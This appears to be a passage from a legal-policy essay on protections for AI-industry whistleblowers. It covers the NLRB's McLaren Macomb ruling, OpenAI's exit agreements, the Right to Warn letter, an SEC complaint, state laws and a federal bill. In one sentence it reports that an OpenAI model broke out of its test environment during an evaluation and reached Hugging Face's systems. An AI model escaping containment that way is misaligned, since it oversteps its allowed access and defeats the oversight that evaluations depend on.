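When the hospital appealed, the Sixth Circuit enforced the Board's order in full in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (September 2024), but it did so under the *Baylor* test. The three judges held that because the hospital had bypassed the union, employees could reasonably infer that it meant to use the agreements against their Section 7 rights. They did not decide whether the Board had been right to overrule *Baylor*.

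They did mention two difficulties for the ruling. They wrote that the hospital's arguments raised the question of whether judging an agreement by its text alone fits a statute mainly concerned with unions and collective bargaining. And since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute, so an employer with an otherwise clean record could ask a court to reject the ruling, and the court would interpret the Act for itself.

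President Trump dismissed Abruzzo in January 2025, and in February acting General Counsel William Cowen withdrew her memo on the ruling. Trump also dismissed Wilcox, one of the three members who voted for the ruling, leaving the Board with too few members to decide cases for most of the year. Employers lost Abruzzo's advice on what they could safely write, but *McLaren Macomb* remained the law.

The Board applied *McLaren Macomb* in April 2026 in *Prime Communications*, where the complaint challenged only the employer's severance agreements. Kaplan had said this was not true of the hospital's case. *Prime Communications* was a weak test of the ruling, however, because the company offered no supporting argument on whether its clauses were too broad. Chairman James Murphy and Member Scott Mayer said in a footnote that they would be open to reconsidering the ruling, but were applying it because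 there was no three-member majority to overrule it.

### The case for overruling it and the case for keeping it

Bandini argues mainly that the Board has long encouraged people to settle disputes privately. She writes that severance agreements help them do this and that workers often depend on the money between jobs. She accuses the 2023 majority of treating any wording that might conceivably discourage protected activity as a surrender of rights. In a 1991 case, *First National Supermarkets*, the Board had read a broadly worded release in context and declined to apply it to future employment. She thinks departing workers would likewise read an ordinary non-disparagement clause as being about the company's public reputation.

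She also argues that most Section 7 rights matter less after people leave a job, because they no longer benefit from better conditions there. She makes an exception for the right to help the Board, since former employees can speak when current ones are afraid to. This is also why she prefers her test to *Baylor*, which let many employers offer clauses that kept witnesses from helping the Board.

An express-waiver rule would be easier for employers to follow than the standard the 2023 majority left undefined. But there is little evidence that the ruling has obstructed severance deals. Bandini gives no figures showing that employers have offered fewer since 2023. A year after the decision, lawyers told Law360 (*Employers Settling In One Year After NLRB Severance Ruling*, 2024) that many early questions had been answered and that employers had found compliant wording. Allyson Belovin, who represents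 unions, called the ruling's effect positive.

The best reason to keep the ruling is the 2023 majority's point that the risk of damages keeps people quiet, which is no less true when a clause is vague. A rule that prohibits only explicit waivers gives employers a reason to write vague clauses. On Bandini's reading of Mammen's agreement, the practice could have made its clause lawful by deleting the exception for subpoenas, but Mammen would hardly have felt freer to talk to the Board.

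OpenAI's case also weakens the claim that former employees have little stake in conditions at their old workplace. Current staff faced the same exit terms, but it was former employees who had seen the full release, and the confidentiality clause discouraged them from sharing what they knew.

### The votes to overrule

In August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy as the NLRB's third Republican member. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that his confirmation would start a review of Biden-era precedents. By late October the NLRB's website listed four members: Murphy, Mayer, Prouty and Macy. Murphy and Mayer now need only Macy's vote for a three-member majority.

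On August 26, the NLRB's chief prosecutor formally listed *McLaren Macomb* among the precedents she wants overruled and pointed to the *Valley Radiology* brief (Carey, 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*). In the same memo, Carey told regional offices to keep investigating and, where justified, prosecuting cases under existing Board law, so workers can still file charges under the ruling.

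On September 23 the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, rejecting one that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* reported that the procedural findings behind that decision may make some other precedents easier to challenge. No Board decision on *McLaren Macomb* itself appears to have followed by early December 2026.

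If the Board overrules *McLaren Macomb*, the change will probably affect pending cases too, since Board decisions usually apply retroactively. A former OpenAI employee who filed a charge now could still make an argument based on the threat to vested equity if the Board returned to *Baylor*, but would probably lose under the explicit-waiver test.

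## What AI workers sought beyond labor law

*McLaren Macomb* offers little protection to a researcher who wants to warn the public about a dangerous AI system, and almost none to a supervisor. Most whistleblower law, which seems a better fit, protects reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no illegal conduct.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with a recent incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government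 employees. Private-sector workers depend on a mix of laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to release former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). The letter asked the companies to close the gap in legal protection themselves. Four of the signers were current OpenAI employees, all of whom signed anonymously, and seven were former OpenAI employees, two of whom signed anonymously. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

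The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But their confidentiality agreements let them take concerns only to the company, which may be the one ignoring the problem. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

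1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let them raise such concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
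4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle is plainly aimed at exit agreements like OpenAI's. The word "hindering" is broad enough to cover excluding a critic from tender offers as well as canceling units. But the principle applies only to criticism about risk, so a company could comply fully and still forbid former staff to complain about pay, which is the kind of speech the Board's ruling protects.

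OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important, and it pointed to the company's anonymous hotline for employees. This meets only part of the second principle, since the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and outside experts.

Companies have good reasons to be wary of the fourth principle. Disclosures could show competitors how a model works or help people get around its safeguards to cause harm. An employee who misjudges a risk and discloses information cannot take it back. Managers might also stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected the discussions to be made public.

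The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should try it first. Until then, the signatories wanted to keep the freedom to go public, which would give a company a reason to set up a good process quickly. Their proposal leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate, and what should happen when the evidence of a risk is a trade secret, as unpublished test results might be.

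### The complaint to the SEC

The letter asked for voluntary commitments, but a federal rule already restricted what OpenAI could make people sign. Rule 21F-17(a) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact. The rule protects any "individual", so a supervisor has the same protection as a junior engineer. It also applies to companies without publicly traded stock.

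In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on July 1 with a letter to the agency's chair, which became public on July 13. In a press release that day, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm listed four alleged violations:

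- non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- confidentiality requirements for agreements that themselves violated securities law
- a waiver of the payments that whistleblowers can receive when their reports lead to successful enforcement

The release that Vox published best supports the last allegation, because it made departing employees give up any such payments. The SEC had sanctioned several companies for similar waivers, including the investment firm BlackRock in 2017. The release is weaker evidence for the first two allegations, because it expressly allowed people to give agencies information. But Kohn's clients had also submitted contracts that people signed to get a job or severance pay, and those may have been worded differently.

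The complainants asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, and to make the company tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. They also wanted a fine for every improper agreement and an order to correct the "culture of secrecy" those agreements had created. Kohn argued that fixing its paperwork was not enough for OpenAI. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC had sanctioned the contractor KBR even though KBR agreed to change its wording and contact people who had signed. Unlike the Board's remedies for unlawful clauses, the SEC's penalties can be large. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in 2024 for violating the rule.

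An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can rely on the rule only if there is also a possible securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about the danger. The lawyers also cited other statutes, including the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. That act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

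Republican senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had supplied the letter to reporters, said OpenAI's practices "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how often employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. He also asked whether OpenAI had granted each request. The answers would have shown whether the alleged consent requirement had any effect in practice. In a letter sent shortly before and published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five other senators had asked Altman whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements.

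Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Kohn said the SEC had replied to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to be public as of early December 2026.

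### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic had also asked departing staff not to criticize it. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in an online forum that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

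Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement clauses ten days after OpenAI announced that it would remove its own, which suggests that the OpenAI dispute prompted the change. Anthropic's promise not to enforce old clauses is close to the first Right to Warn principle, and both cover only criticism about safety. Anthropic made the promise in a forum comment, which does not formally amend a contract, so it leaves a doubt like the one Barnes had about OpenAI's emails.

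Companies were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and had done so after press reports about its non-disparagement clauses. Without the full policy, outsiders cannot tell whether a company offers an anonymous way to reach regulators and independent experts, as the letter called for.

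### State laws

California limited non-disparagement clauses before the OpenAI dispute. Since 2022, separation agreements in California cannot stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause must include a statement to that effect. The employer must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met the five-day minimum. The law covers managers as well as their staff, but it does not help people who want to talk about risks that break no law.

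SB 53, which California passed in 2025 to regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, protects some warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but only if the danger is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees can report their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports.

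The main weakness of SB 53 is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors or an engineer on a product team who discovers the same danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened other safeguards.

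SB 53 also requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights and give them a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The notice requirement partly addresses a problem for departing OpenAI employees, who had a week to find out what the law protected.

Illinois followed with SB 315, a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the law's requirements for internal whistleblower reporting as stronger than those in California and New York. SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report violations of the new law in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

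### The federal bill

In May 2025, Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced a bill that would cover many more people. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office cites his letter to OpenAI as background and blames AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging people from going to the government.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, with no exclusion for supervisors. They could report three things:

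- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

An employee would need only a reasonable belief that someone had failed to deal properly with a danger, even if that belief turned out to be wrong. Unlike under SB 53, the danger would not have to be catastrophic.

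Suppose a former OpenAI team lead who signed the 2024 release tells a senator that the company ignored evidence that a model could help people build biological weapons. OpenAI could not defend itself by citing the lead's promise of silence, because under the bill no contract could waive the right to make such a report. If OpenAI canceled the lead's units in response, that would probably count as retaliation, which the bill forbids both during and after employment. The lead could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court despite the release's arbitration clause. The remedies for people who lose their jobs over a report include reinstatement and double back pay.

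The bill covers reports to Congress, regulators, law enforcement and people within the company who can act on them, so it would not protect the lead for giving the same warning to a newspaper. For the same reason, it would not have let Kokotajlo criticize OpenAI in public. It also would not have protected his units when he refused to sign, because it forbids retaliation for making a report, not for turning down a contract.

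The bill would stop an employer from using an overly broad clause against a protected report, but unlike *McLaren Macomb*, it would not make it illegal to offer one. An employee who did not know about this protection might sign the clause, believe it and say nothing.

An employee who is fired after reporting a danger still has to show that the report and the firing are connected. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The bill would make such cases easier to bring by adopting the burdens of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal.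 The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in the summer of 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They say the amendment added coverage of contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

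A competing House proposal would protect fewer reports. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. It would not cover reports of dangers that break no law. But it would require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so an employee who revealed that a company was ignoring its plan would be reporting a violation.

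The draft would also place a three-year suspension on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws such as SB 53 and SB 315 most. If courts decided that the suspension covered these laws' whistleblower sections, employees in California could lose protection for warning about catastrophic but legal risks. California's older limits on non-disparagement clauses would probably survive, because they apply to employers in every industry.
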